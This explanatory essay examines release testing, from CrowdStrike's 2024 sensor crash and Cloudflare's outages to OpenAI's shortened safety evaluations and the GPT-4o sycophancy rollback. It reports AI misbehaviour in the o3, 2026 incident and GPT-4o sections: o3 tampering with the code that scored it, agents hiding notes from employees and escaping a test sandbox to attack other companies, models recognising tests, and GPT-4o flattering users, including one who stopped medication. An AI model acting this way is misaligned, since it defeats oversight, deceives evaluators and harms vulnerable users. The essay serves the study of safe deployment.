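### Twenty values for twenty-one fields

In February 2024, CrowdStrike released a version of the sensor that could detect attacks misusing named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to each other. The company's engineers could then write detection rules for these attacks and send them out as content. Each rule had 21 fields, and engineers could fill each field with either a specific pattern to look for or a wildcard, which matches anything. The sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with the 21 fields.

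The mismatch did no harm as long as the 21st field held a wildcard, because the sensor then did not need to read a 21st value. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) shows that the field held a wildcard in every test and release before 19 July.

| Date in 2024 | Test or release | 21st field | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 28 February | Tests during development, including 12 automated cases | Wildcard | Passed |
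| 5 March | Stress test on a range of operating systems | Wildcard | Passed |
| 5 March | First rule released to customers | Wildcard | Worked |
| 8–24 April | Three more rules released | Wildcard | Worked |
| 19 July | Two more rules released | Specific pattern in one rule | Crash |

On 19 July the sensor tried to read a 21st value, read memory beyond the end of the list instead, and crashed Windows. Meyers compared this to moving a chess piece to a square that isn't on the board. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but at first someone had to restart each crashed machine by hand and delete the file. About 99% of Windows sensors were back online by 29 July.

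The validator missed the fault because it compared each new rule with a written definition that listed 21 fields, so a rule that used all 21 passed. It did not run the rule on a sensor, so it could not find an error in the definition. Microsoft's certification of the sensor had a similar gap, since it covered only the content files that existed at the time.

### What the track record was worth

CrowdStrike justified releasing the July rules by citing the March test, its confidence in the validator, and "previous successful IPC Template Instance deployments", meaning the four earlier rules. The Stack, a technology news site, expected readers to sum this up as "it worked last time so this time should be fine".

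The record probably looked impressive. Suppose that the earlier rules had run on five million computers for 100 days. That would be 500 million machine-days without a crash, and the rule of three would put the daily risk below 3 in 500 million. But the risk that a new rule would cause a crash was the product of two probabilities:

P(crash) = P(the rule uses the 21st field) × P(crash if it does)

The first probability was zero for all the earlier rules, so they could not have caused this crash even though the second was close to 1. Like the Boeing 787's power fault, which could not appear before day 248, this fault could not appear until a rule used the 21st field. Running the earlier rules on more computers or for more months would not have revealed it.

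The validator's own record was better evidence, because it covered many kinds of rule. Meyers testified that CrowdStrike had used the validator for over a decade and that, to his knowledge, this problem had never occurred before. At 10 to 12 updates a day, a decade comes to about 40,000 updates. But even if the July update had been a typical one, by the rule of three a decade without a disaster is consistent with a true rate of up to three per decade, which is a high risk for updates that reach every customer at once.

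A test on a single computer in CrowdStrike's offices would probably have revealed the fault within minutes, because the fault caused a crash the next time Windows notified the sensor of activity on a pipe. Microsoft's file-deleting fault, by contrast, affected about one installation in 10,000, so finding it required many testers.

### A test the process did not require

CrowdStrike's procedure required a stress test when the company introduced a new type of rule, and it ran that test in March. Later rules of the same type had to pass only the validator, so there was no scheduled stress test for anyone to cancel. When a congressman asked whether someone had gone outside the process, Meyers answered, "It was not a lack of following the process." Asked who had decided to launch the update, he described it as standard procedure and named nobody.

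CrowdStrike's plan already allowed an old result to stand in for a new one. The company did not loosen the plan after testing began, so strictly speaking this was not erosion. A garage would be doing the same if its rules let it pass a car's brakes because they passed last year. Such a rule may be harder to catch than a skipped stage, because nobody has to ask for an exception.

CrowdStrike had a reason for working this way, since attackers change their methods quickly and customers are less protected while they wait for new content. According to The Stack, the company had said that the July update targeted malicious pipes newly observed in cyberattacks. But the preliminary review gives the less urgent purpose of gathering data on possible new techniques. An hour's trial on the company's own machines would have reduced customers' protection very little.

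The danger was also known. Representative Eric Swalwell pointed out at the hearing that another security company, Symantec, had crashed customers' computers with a faulty update in 2007. Symantec had then begun to release updates in steps.

### The remedies and how a staged rollout works

CrowdStrike fixed the specific fault within weeks. It corrected the number of values, added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list, and made the validator stricter. It also began testing every new rule, even if it had already tested that type of rule, and made sure to test each field with something other than a wildcard.

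The larger change was a staged rollout for content. Before such a rollout, a company decides how to group its customers' machines, what to measure at each step (such as the number of crashes), and how long to wait before moving to a larger group. If the measurements are abnormal, it withdraws the update. CrowdStrike now sends content to its own computers first, then to early adopters, then to customers in general.

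Whether a staged rollout catches a fault depends on how many machines the fault crashes and how soon. Suppose a company with ten million machines sends an update to 1,000 of them, then to 50,000, then to the rest. A fault that crashes every machine will get no further than the first 1,000, but one that crashes one machine in 10,000 has about a 10% chance of appearing in that group. It will probably crash about five machines in the second group, but the company will stop only if it can tell those five crashes from the usual daily number. If the company waits an hour at each step, a fault that takes three days to appear will reach every machine.

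CrowdStrike also now lets customers put their test machines in the early group, delay updates to critical machines, or refuse updates altogether. Meyers acknowledged that delaying updates leaves machines with less current protection.

CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) reports that the new system for distributing content is in place and that customers can also lock their machines to a particular version. It gives no figures for how many customers use these controls. A company executive told IT Brew that outside reviewers had confirmed the changes. Allie Mellen, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told the same publication that she had seen many customers prioritize staggered rollouts. The University of Alabama, for example, announced within days of the crash that it would install updates on test systems first, then on less critical systems, then on the rest.

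### Cloudflare's outages of 2025

Sixteen months after the CrowdStrike crash, Cloudflare, whose network delivers and protects websites, was also still releasing code more gradually than configuration. It ran new software first on its own employees' traffic, then on traffic for growing shares of its customers, and could reverse a release automatically. But a separate system sent configuration changes to the whole network within seconds.

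On 18 November 2025, a configuration file caused what Cloudflare (2025) called its worst outage since 2019. The company uses a machine-learning model to tell bots from human visitors, and every few minutes it sends its machines a new file listing the features the model should consider. The model normally used about 60 features, and the software had a limit of 200. A change to a database's permissions filled the file with duplicates, which took it past the limit and made the software fail. Core traffic was largely back to normal after about three hours.

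Engineers were introducing the database change gradually, but each new file went to the whole network at once. Some files came from parts of the database that had changed and others from parts that hadn't, so the network kept failing and recovering, which made the engineers wrongly suspect an attack.

Cloudflare's first list of remedies included stricter checks on its own configuration files and more "global kill switches", which turn off a feature everywhere, but not staged rollout for configuration. Seventeen days later, on 5 December, a kill switch triggered the next outage.

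Cloudflare began gradually increasing how much data from each request its firewall could examine, to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. During the rollout, engineers noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. They turned the tool off with a kill switch, and that change reached the whole network within seconds. According to Cloudflare (2025), the outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of its web traffic.

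This outage closely resembles CrowdStrike's. Engineers had used the kill switch successfully several times and followed the standard procedure for it. But they had never applied it to a rule that runs another set of rules, and the code for that case contained an error that had gone unnoticed for years. After the November outage, Cloudflare had told customers that it planned to limit the damage a single update could do, but it had not finished the work.

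*The Pulse*, The Pragmatic Engineer's newsletter for software engineers, suggests that companies put off gradual rollout for every configuration file because it takes a lot of effort, slows development, and has no visible benefit when it succeeds. It describes the work as a poor investment for smaller companies. It also cites a Google outage in which a faulty policy change spread worldwide within seconds. Cloudflare conceded in *Code Orange* (2025), its plan for preventing further outages, that near-instant changes are useful in many cases but "rarely necessary".

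### The new rollout rules

That plan, which Cloudflare published on 19 December, would apply the same rules to configuration changes as to software by the end of March 2026. Each team that runs a service must define which measurements indicate success or failure, how the rollout will proceed, and what to do if it goes wrong. The system checks the measurements at each step and automatically reverses the change if any of them indicates failure.

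The plan led to another outage before it was complete. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes an automated task meant to replace risky manual work. It was supposed to remove blocks of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted on Cloudflare's network, but a mistake in its request also selected the blocks they still wanted. Engineers had tested the steps that a customer would take, but not the task acting on its own. No automatic check halted the task, and it withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks in 50 minutes before an engineer stopped it. Most customers were unaffected because it worked through the blocks gradually. Full recovery came six hours after the outage began.

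Cloudflare announced in a second *Code Orange* (2026) post, on 1 May, that it had finished the work. It says that "in most cases" its configuration changes now go out progressively, with monitoring and automatic reversal. It expects the new system to detect a file like November's before it affects more than a small percentage of traffic.

Staged releases can also be frequent. Cloudflare sends changes to Workers, its service for running customers' programs, to free customers first. In one week in spring 2026, it started more than 50 such releases, about seven a day. That is not far below the 10 to 12 content updates a day that CrowdStrike had been sending to everyone at once.

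## OpenAI's pre-release testing: from months to days, 2023 to 2026

CrowdStrike and Cloudflare could tell an update was faulty because machines crashed or traffic stopped. Developers of large AI models have to look for less visible problems, such as a model's ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. A model may show this ability only once a tester finds the right way to ask.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Testers had up to six months with it before release and found dangerous abilities only after two months, according to a single person familiar with the work cited by Windows Central. The testers were partly inventing their methods as they went, so the same search might be quicker today. Two years after GPT-4's release, people testing a much stronger OpenAI model said they had days to do it.

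### What OpenAI promised in 2023

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it does if it finds them. OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in December 2023. It covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models acting on their own. OpenAI would rate each model low, medium, high or critical for each risk, before and after adding safeguards. It would release a model only if the rating with safeguards was medium or lower, and develop it further only if that rating was high or lower.

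OpenAI promised to test before, during and after training, and whenever a model's effective compute had more than doubled. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. A model with sixteen times its predecessor's effective compute would have gone through about four rounds of tests during training. Testers would also use versions stripped of safeguards and fine-tuned (given extra training) for a particular misuse, to find out the worst the model could do. Independent outsiders would audit the results.

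OpenAI set no minimum length for any of these tests and kept every decision within the company. The chief executive or a deputy made the final decisions, which the board could reverse. An internal Safety Advisory Group could only make recommendations, and leaders could decide without them. OpenAI planned to pause only as a last resort. It also planned safety drills, recommended at least once a year, partly to practise withstanding "the pressures of our business or our culture".

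OpenAI's plan specified what the company would test, when, and what result permitted release. It set no minimum testing time, so OpenAI could cut the tests from months to days without breaking a written promise. In that respect, the plan resembled Microsoft's preview rings more than the FDA's two-month rule.

### GPT-4o in one week

GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was the first big test of the framework. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported, citing three anonymous sources, that the company's leaders had set the launch date and testers squeezed the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. One of the three sources said, "We basically failed at the process."

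A spokesperson replied that OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the testing team, also anonymous, said that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but that the timing was "squeezed" and the team did not want to work that way again. The company promised to allow more time in future.

The team had prepared for the rush by rehearsing for a few weeks, so that it could start as soon as the model was ready, and by booking human evaluators in several cities. In April it had also agreed with company leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This fallback was a good idea because a bad result would have been easier to accept if it didn't cancel the launch. But it could work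 only if a week was long enough for the tests to find anything alarming.

The deadline explains the length of the tests better than reassurance does. Leaders chose the date before anyone had results for the final model, so good results can't have prompted the schedule. Confidence probably made the schedule easier to accept, though. Even the employees who were dismayed by the rush expected GPT-4o to pass, and planning a party would have seemed reckless if anyone had seriously expected it to fail. They were probably right about this model, since its release led to no catastrophe of the kind the framework covers. (The GPT-4o update of April 2025 went wrong in a different way.)

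### Old results for new models

During training, developers save versions of the model, which they often call checkpoints. Because training continues during testing, testers may examine a different checkpoint from the one the company releases.

In December 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons step by step before answering. In the system card, its report on the model's tests, OpenAI (2024) explained that the tests for catastrophic risks, and those by outside experts who tried to make the model misbehave, had used a near-final snapshot. The released version had the same base model but followed instructions and formats better. OpenAI concluded that "prior frontier testing results are applicable for these improvements", though it did run its tests for harmful content on the released version.

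The judgement may well have been correct, since the changes were small. But better instruction-following might still affect measured dangerous abilities. A model can fail an automated test because it loses track of a long task or gives its answer in the wrong format, and a version that avoids these mistakes can score higher without knowing anything more. The direct way to check would have been to rerun a few of the catastrophic-risk tests on the released version.

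According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the Financial Times reported a larger substitution in April 2025. OpenAI had run its specialised misuse tests, which involve fine-tuning and outside experts, only on older and less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini, a newer model, included a finding that a fine-tuned GPT-4o could solve a certain biological task, but no such result for anything newer. OpenAI replied that it followed best practice and documented its methods openly. No industry-wide rule required fine-tuning, but OpenAI had promised it in its own framework.

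In both cases the company relied on reassuring results from one model when it released another. Time pressure may also have played a part, because fine-tuned tests are slow and expensive, but OpenAI's stated justification for o1 was that the old results still applied. CrowdStrike had reasoned similarly about its four earlier rules.

### Days for o3

The Financial Times also reported that staff and outside groups had recently been given just days to evaluate OpenAI's models. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) notes that the newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter. Testers were then evaluating o3, a successor to o1, and sources attributed the hurry to competition from companies such as Meta, Google and xAI.

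METR, a research nonprofit, was one of the third-party evaluators (outside organizations that test a model, usually with access granted by its developer). In the o3 system card, OpenAI wrote that METR worked for 15 days and had tested earlier snapshots of the model. METR estimated that o3 could complete, half the time, tasks that would take a person about an hour and a half, which was better than it had expected from the trend in earlier models. It also caught o3 cheating in roughly 1% of attempts. In one exercise, o3 was supposed to make a program run faster, and in 5 of 24 attempts it tampered with the code that measured its score.

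By the rule of three, a tester needs about 300 attempts to be reasonably sure of seeing something that a model does 1% of the time. METR had enough time to catch the cheating. It also did not conclude that o3 posed a significant catastrophic risk, but that finding is less secure. METR wrote that it had tested the model in "a relatively short time" and with only simple software for letting it act on its own, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. It expected that more effort would have drawn out higher performance.

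### The framework revised

OpenAI published a new version of the framework on 15 April 2025, four days after the Financial Times report, and released o3 the next day. The system card describes o3 and the smaller o4-mini as the first models launched under the new version. Testing had started before the new terms were public, so OpenAI in effect amended the framework during o3's testing. The table compares the 2023 framework with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

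| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| When to test | Before, during and after training, and whenever effective compute more than doubles | Before release, and during development if forecasts suggest a severe risk |
| Main method | A range of tests, including on versions fine-tuned for misuse | Automated tests, with slower expert tests as a check; fine-tuning depends on what access users will have |
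| Outside checks | Independent audits of the results | Outside evaluation if OpenAI thinks it warranted, "when available and feasible" |
| Safety drills | Recommended at least yearly | Given lower priority |
| A model rated critical | Develop further only if safeguards lower the rating to high | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

The revision tightened some parts of the framework and loosened others. The rule for critical models became stricter, and OpenAI lowered the threshold for rating a model critical on cyberattacks. One of the two ways to meet that threshold had required a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws across all software projects, while the new wording required only "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI added detailed requirements for safeguards, but it dropped persuasion from the framework and removed the trigger tied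 to computing power.

OpenAI also wrote into the framework the practice of carrying results over from one model to the next. A model adapted from one that OpenAI had rated below the high threshold would ordinarily need no additional safety measures. An incremental update would come under the framework if it brought "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", so tests for dangerous abilities would be required only after somebody had noticed such an increase. General tests might reveal it, but they could easily miss an increase limited to one dangerous field.

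OpenAI gave reasons that bear on both explanations. It wrote that its models' limitations had so far "given us confidence" that they were safe to release. That suggests reassurance, but the company presented this period as nearly over and argued that stronger models would need more safeguards. Its case for automated tests was more clearly about speed. OpenAI was improving its models more often and wanted tests suited to "a faster cadence of model deployment".

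The clearest sign of competition is a clause in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that lets the company lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with dangerous abilities and weaker safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had really changed, judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully add to it, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

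A reasonable argument for this is that if criminals can already use a rival's model to plan attacks, withholding a similar one protects few people and deprives many others of its benefits. But if several companies adopted the same clause, each could cut its safeguards to slightly above the weakest competitor's and still meet the last condition. The clause shows that OpenAI allowed for competitors' conduct in the plan itself, but it doesn't explain why o3's testers had only days, because it concerns safeguards and not the length of tests.

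An independent critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, judged that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI had left itself so much discretion over how sure it needed to be. It also noted that the company had not yet worked out how it would respond to a model with critical abilities.

### Whether automated tests make up for lost time

In July 2026, some evaluators said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that they had far less time before a release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks. They were describing the leading AI companies in general, not only OpenAI. Evaluators often share one connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit, which reduces their testing time further. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said these problems arise because companies give access voluntarily, so evaluators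 have to stay on good terms with them.

OpenAI defends its shorter testing periods by saying that automated tests accomplish more in less time. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems in 2025, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

This is clearly right for some kinds of test. Suppose an evaluation has 1,000 questions, and an expert needs an hour to put each one to the model and grade the answer. The expert would need 25 weeks of full-time work, while a computer could finish overnight and repeat the test on every snapshot of the model. OpenAI's best evidence came in August 2026, with a model called Astra. The company's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how evaluations over "the past few days", together with expert assessments, were enough to raise the alarm about Astra's hacking ability.

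Showing that a model has a dangerous ability takes less evidence than showing that it doesn't, because one successful attack proves the ability and a week of failed attempts can't rule it out. OpenAI accepted this in its 2025 framework, where it treated any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model might do. It also described its automated tests as proxies for the abilities of concern. If a model scores below the threshold on these proxies, the Safety Advisory Group can decide that no further testing is needed, so experts may never examine an ability that the proxies miss.

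Automated tests also become less reliable over time, and running the same tests faster would not fix that. Astra scored 100% on a published test of turning known software flaws into attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Chan told Axios that models were increasingly cheating on tests and recognising when they were being tested.

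Some behaviour also takes time to develop, like the power fault in the Boeing 787. In August 2026 OpenAI staff said the company's AI agents had left one another notes on a message board that employees did not know about. The agents had been doing this for months before some of them attacked another company's systems. Running many one-day tests in parallel could not reveal behaviour that develops over months.

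### The incident and the pause of 2026

That attack took place in mid-July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills. The models broke out of the isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, OpenAI then paused parts of its AI development over safety for the first time.

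| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, which had not been involved in the attack, and paused work on it that did not meet new security rules |
| 18 August | Announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
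| 1 September | Rated Astra critical, the first of its models at that level, and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| Early September | Began releasing it as GPT-6 Astra |

The paused training was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it now required "stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout all of training", where "aligned" means acting as the developers intend. OpenAI had previously monitored only the work it considered riskiest, but it now monitored all reinforcement learning and all tests in which models of a certain strength could use tools. If staff could not show within 30 minutes that an alert was false, they were supposed to stop the activity. The monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work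 it covered.

So OpenAI asked for less evidence while the news was good, then for more after bad news. Competition alone can't explain this, because OpenAI slowed down even though the pressure to release quickly was probably at least as strong as it had been in 2024. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* notes that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic were both preparing to go public, and that Anthropic had said days earlier that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary.

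The change may show that recent results influence how much testing a company thinks it needs, but other explanations are possible. Astra was more dangerous than earlier models and deserved more testing however worried the company was. The attack was also public and embarrassing, and Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom argued that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". There is no public evidence that short release tests caused the attack, which exposed weak isolation and monitoring during testing.

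OpenAI had also committed in its 2025 framework to halt development after a critical rating until it had specified adequate safeguards. It had expected to update the framework before any model received that rating, but in August 2026 it was still rewriting it. The company therefore set the new standards while a strong model was waiting, let work that met them continue, and then decided for itself that Astra qualified for release. The threshold set in 2023 and revised in 2025 made OpenAI slow down, but the company largely improvised the conditions for resuming.

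Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, welcomed the pause. In her view, such pacing requires only enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not a fixed delay. This is a fair objection to judging any test by how long it takes, since a company that fixes a weak test within a week does better than one that repeats it for six months. But whether the time was enough depends on the quality of the evidence, and some of the evidence for Astra was again a count of zero.

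OpenAI had recreated the conditions of the July attack and planted tempting targets around the assigned task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went after these targets in 56% of tests when its usual safeguards were off, while Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but 100 such tests without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate of 3%. OpenAI also designed the tests around a kind of failure it already knew about, and a model that recognised the trap could have behaved differently elsewhere. OpenAI did not rely on this result alone and released Astra with monitors that could stop unauthorised actions.

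Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's AI agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked. Faster research means new models need testing more often, and the company was losing people who had run that testing. Heidecke had left by August. By early October David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. By mid-November, less than three months after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, it had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

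## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: user tests against expert doubts

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o went through all the usual tests, and only the expert testers had doubts. OpenAI released it and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and encouraged harmful impulses. There is no sign that testing was rushed as it was in 2024, when testers had one week to evaluate the original GPT-4o before its launch.

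### The steps before a release

GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes its review process. OpenAI had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in a year. For each one, engineers combined many small training changes into a candidate version and then tested it.

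Automated evaluations scored the candidate model's answers on subjects such as mathematics, coding and general chat. Internal experts also spent time talking with it, in what OpenAI called "vibe checks", to catch problems the other tests might miss. Safety tests mostly checked whether a malicious user could get dangerous help from it. If the candidate looked like an improvement, OpenAI ran a small A/B test, comparing users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers, and how they used the product.

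The safety tests for misuse were blocking, meaning a model had to pass them before release. OpenAI also tested for deception and for hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact), but it used those results more to track progress than to stop a launch. The experts' hands-on testing was advisory, so it only gave decision-makers an opinion to weigh.

### The decision and the rollback

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers made many versions of the update and A/B tested the few that scored best on intelligence and safety. The winner was a version they called HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to ChatGPT each day.

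Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off. One member said it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI says the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its users and agree with them, and that some were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the team had set up a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, the experts had identified the fault before launch.

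OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because users in the A/B test had responded well. Neither the company nor the Times has named who made the decision. Neither mentions a deadline, so good early results explain the launch better than haste does.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. The release note, which BGR reproduced, listed improvements to memory and to scientific and technical problem-solving, along with "subtle changes to the way it responds". Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a more worrying exchange, in which a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through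 the walls. ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### Why users' approval could not reveal the fault

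Reinforcement learning can combine several reward signals to score a model's answers. For this update, OpenAI had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had together weakened the main reward signal that limited sycophancy. The ratings had probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

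OpenAI then tested the result partly by counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This measure is reassuring but shares the product's bias, so the same fault that makes the product worse also raises its score.

Suppose users' ratings reflect an answer's usefulness plus a bonus for flattery. The old version scores 70 for usefulness and 5 for flattery, a total of 75. The new one scores 65 and 15, a total of 80, so it wins the A/B test although it is less useful. Testing it on a million users instead of a thousand would only make OpenAI more certain that it was better. A larger sample reduces chance errors, such as those that mislead researchers who look at a trial too early, but it does not remove a bias that most users share.

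Training on the ratings makes this worse, because flattery may be easier to increase than usefulness. Lambert (2025) argued in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that a model trained on several rewards will improve on whichever is simplest, and that the user-feedback reward was probably too easy to exploit.

Daily return visits had a similar weakness as a measure. In the autumn of 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. An increase in visits was therefore not clearly good news, although the study does not show that heavy use caused these outcomes, since lonely or troubled people may use ChatGPT more.

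Lambert also quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who thought sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Users in an A/B test do both. Once the update was public, people could read flattering replies that others had received, which may partly explain why the reaction was so different.

An A/B test can detect flattery if someone other than the user scores the answers. OpenAI later did this with GPT-5. It could have done something similar in April, since Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, prohibited sycophancy, but no test before launch measured it.

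### An expert test without the power to block

OpenAI carried out the expert testing, and there is no evidence that it cut the testing short. It had not publicly promised to stop a launch if experts had doubts. Launching HH therefore broke no known rule and was not erosion in the strict sense of loosening a written plan.

OpenAI's hands-on stage was meant to catch what automated evaluations and A/B tests might miss. When it did, the company set the finding aside because those evaluations and the A/B test looked good. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, called this the biggest miss of the episode.

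The decision was harder at the time than it looks in hindsight. Lambert pointed out that new models often seem odd in ways that are hard to pin down, and that OpenAI probably had hundreds of other signals, many of them favourable. If one uneasy tester could veto a release, the company might lose many good updates. But OpenAI could have delayed HH without abandoning it, by running the A/B test for a few more days while someone scored a sample of the answers for flattery. That would have either confirmed the testers' impression or given OpenAI a better reason to overrule it.

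### The promised changes

OpenAI's most important promise was to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It committed to doing this on the basis of indirect measurements or qualitative signals, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also promised to:

- test for sycophancy before launches and improve its other automated evaluations and A/B tests
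- give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision
- sometimes let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before release
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations

OpenAI did begin reporting sycophancy tests. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives GPT-4o a score of 0.145 on a set of fixed conversations and the main GPT-5 model 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, a random sample of answers showed 69% less sycophancy toward free users and 75% less toward paying users.

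These results are encouraging, but OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the scoring method misses some subtle kind of flattery, the model may learn it, and a test that uses a similar method will miss it too. OpenAI did not say how much the two methods differed. Its system cards for the ChatGPT updates of November 2025 and March 2026 include no sycophancy results, and the contents page of the August 2026 card lists no section on the subject.

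GPT-5 also launched in August 2025 before OpenAI had reliable tests for emotional dependence on the chatbot. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, published that October, reports results from deliberately difficult conversations. The default model from August gave acceptable answers about 51% of the time in conversations testing for emotional reliance and 27% of the time when the user showed signs of conditions such as psychosis or mania. An updated model scored 98% and 93%. By November, OpenAI had made both tests part of its standard review before release.

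OpenAI went ahead with three later releases even though some results on such tests got worse. The details come from *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6* (2026).

| Released model | Results that got worse in automated tests | Results from A/B tests or other online experiments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025 | Mental health and emotional reliance, slightly | Mental health slightly better, reliance worse, both uncertain |
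| GPT-5.3 Instant, March 2026 | Self-harm | No increase in undesirable answers on self-harm |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Self-harm, in simulated conversations | No increase in undesirable answers on self-harm, mental health or reliance |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of acceptable answers in the simulated self-harm conversations fell from 96.7% to 90.1%, so the share of unacceptable ones tripled. OpenAI builds these conversations to be difficult, and they do not measure how often ordinary users get bad answers. The new model also did better than every version OpenAI listed from before June 2026, so releasing it may have been reasonable.

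The online evidence was better than in April 2025 because OpenAI was now looking for harmful answers instead of asking whether users were pleased. But harmful answers are rare, and the company had acknowledged in the GPT-5.1 addendum that small A/B tests measure them imprecisely. Suppose the old version gives an average of one harmful answer per 100,000 conversations and the new version gives three. If each is tested on 100,000 conversations, there is about a 22% chance that the new version will produce no more harmful answers than the old one.

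In March 2026, OpenAI promised to keep monitoring after launch and to "investigate the disparities between our offline evaluations and online testing". It repeated that sentence in August. By then, results from users had again been favourable for a release that another test gave reason to question.

OpenAI did not specify in its promise how bad a result had to be to block a launch, so these cases don't prove that it broke the promise. The company may also have held back other versions without announcing it. Outsiders can't easily check, and Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

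The promise to communicate is easier to check. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for May 2026 announce a change as small as giving fewer bullet-heavy answers. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) explains the August update at length and claims that the model corrects users when agreeing would not help them. The document doesn't list known limitations, but it links to the system card, which includes the worse self-harm result.

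### Whether the quick rollback shows the system working

Lambert thought OpenAI had responded very well. The episode lasted about three and a half days, and the company then published an unusually frank account of its mistakes. Its Model Spec had also given the public a standard for judging the update. On this view, no set of tests can anticipate everything that hundreds of millions of people will ask, so a company needs to notice problems quickly and reverse them. OpenAI argued similarly that real-world use helps it find subtle problems.

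The quick response limited the harm from HH. But OpenAI had given the update to everyone within about a day, before it spent the weekend monitoring the results. The quick response also depended on the fault being so obvious that people made fun of it. An update with a less obvious fault might have stayed in use much longer.

That seems to have happened with GG, the late-March version that OpenAI went back to. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was also too flattering. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had publicly complained that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Researchers had told Fortune (2025) that fully addressing sycophancy would take substantial changes to how companies train models. GPT-4o remained the default until GPT-5 replaced it in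 August.

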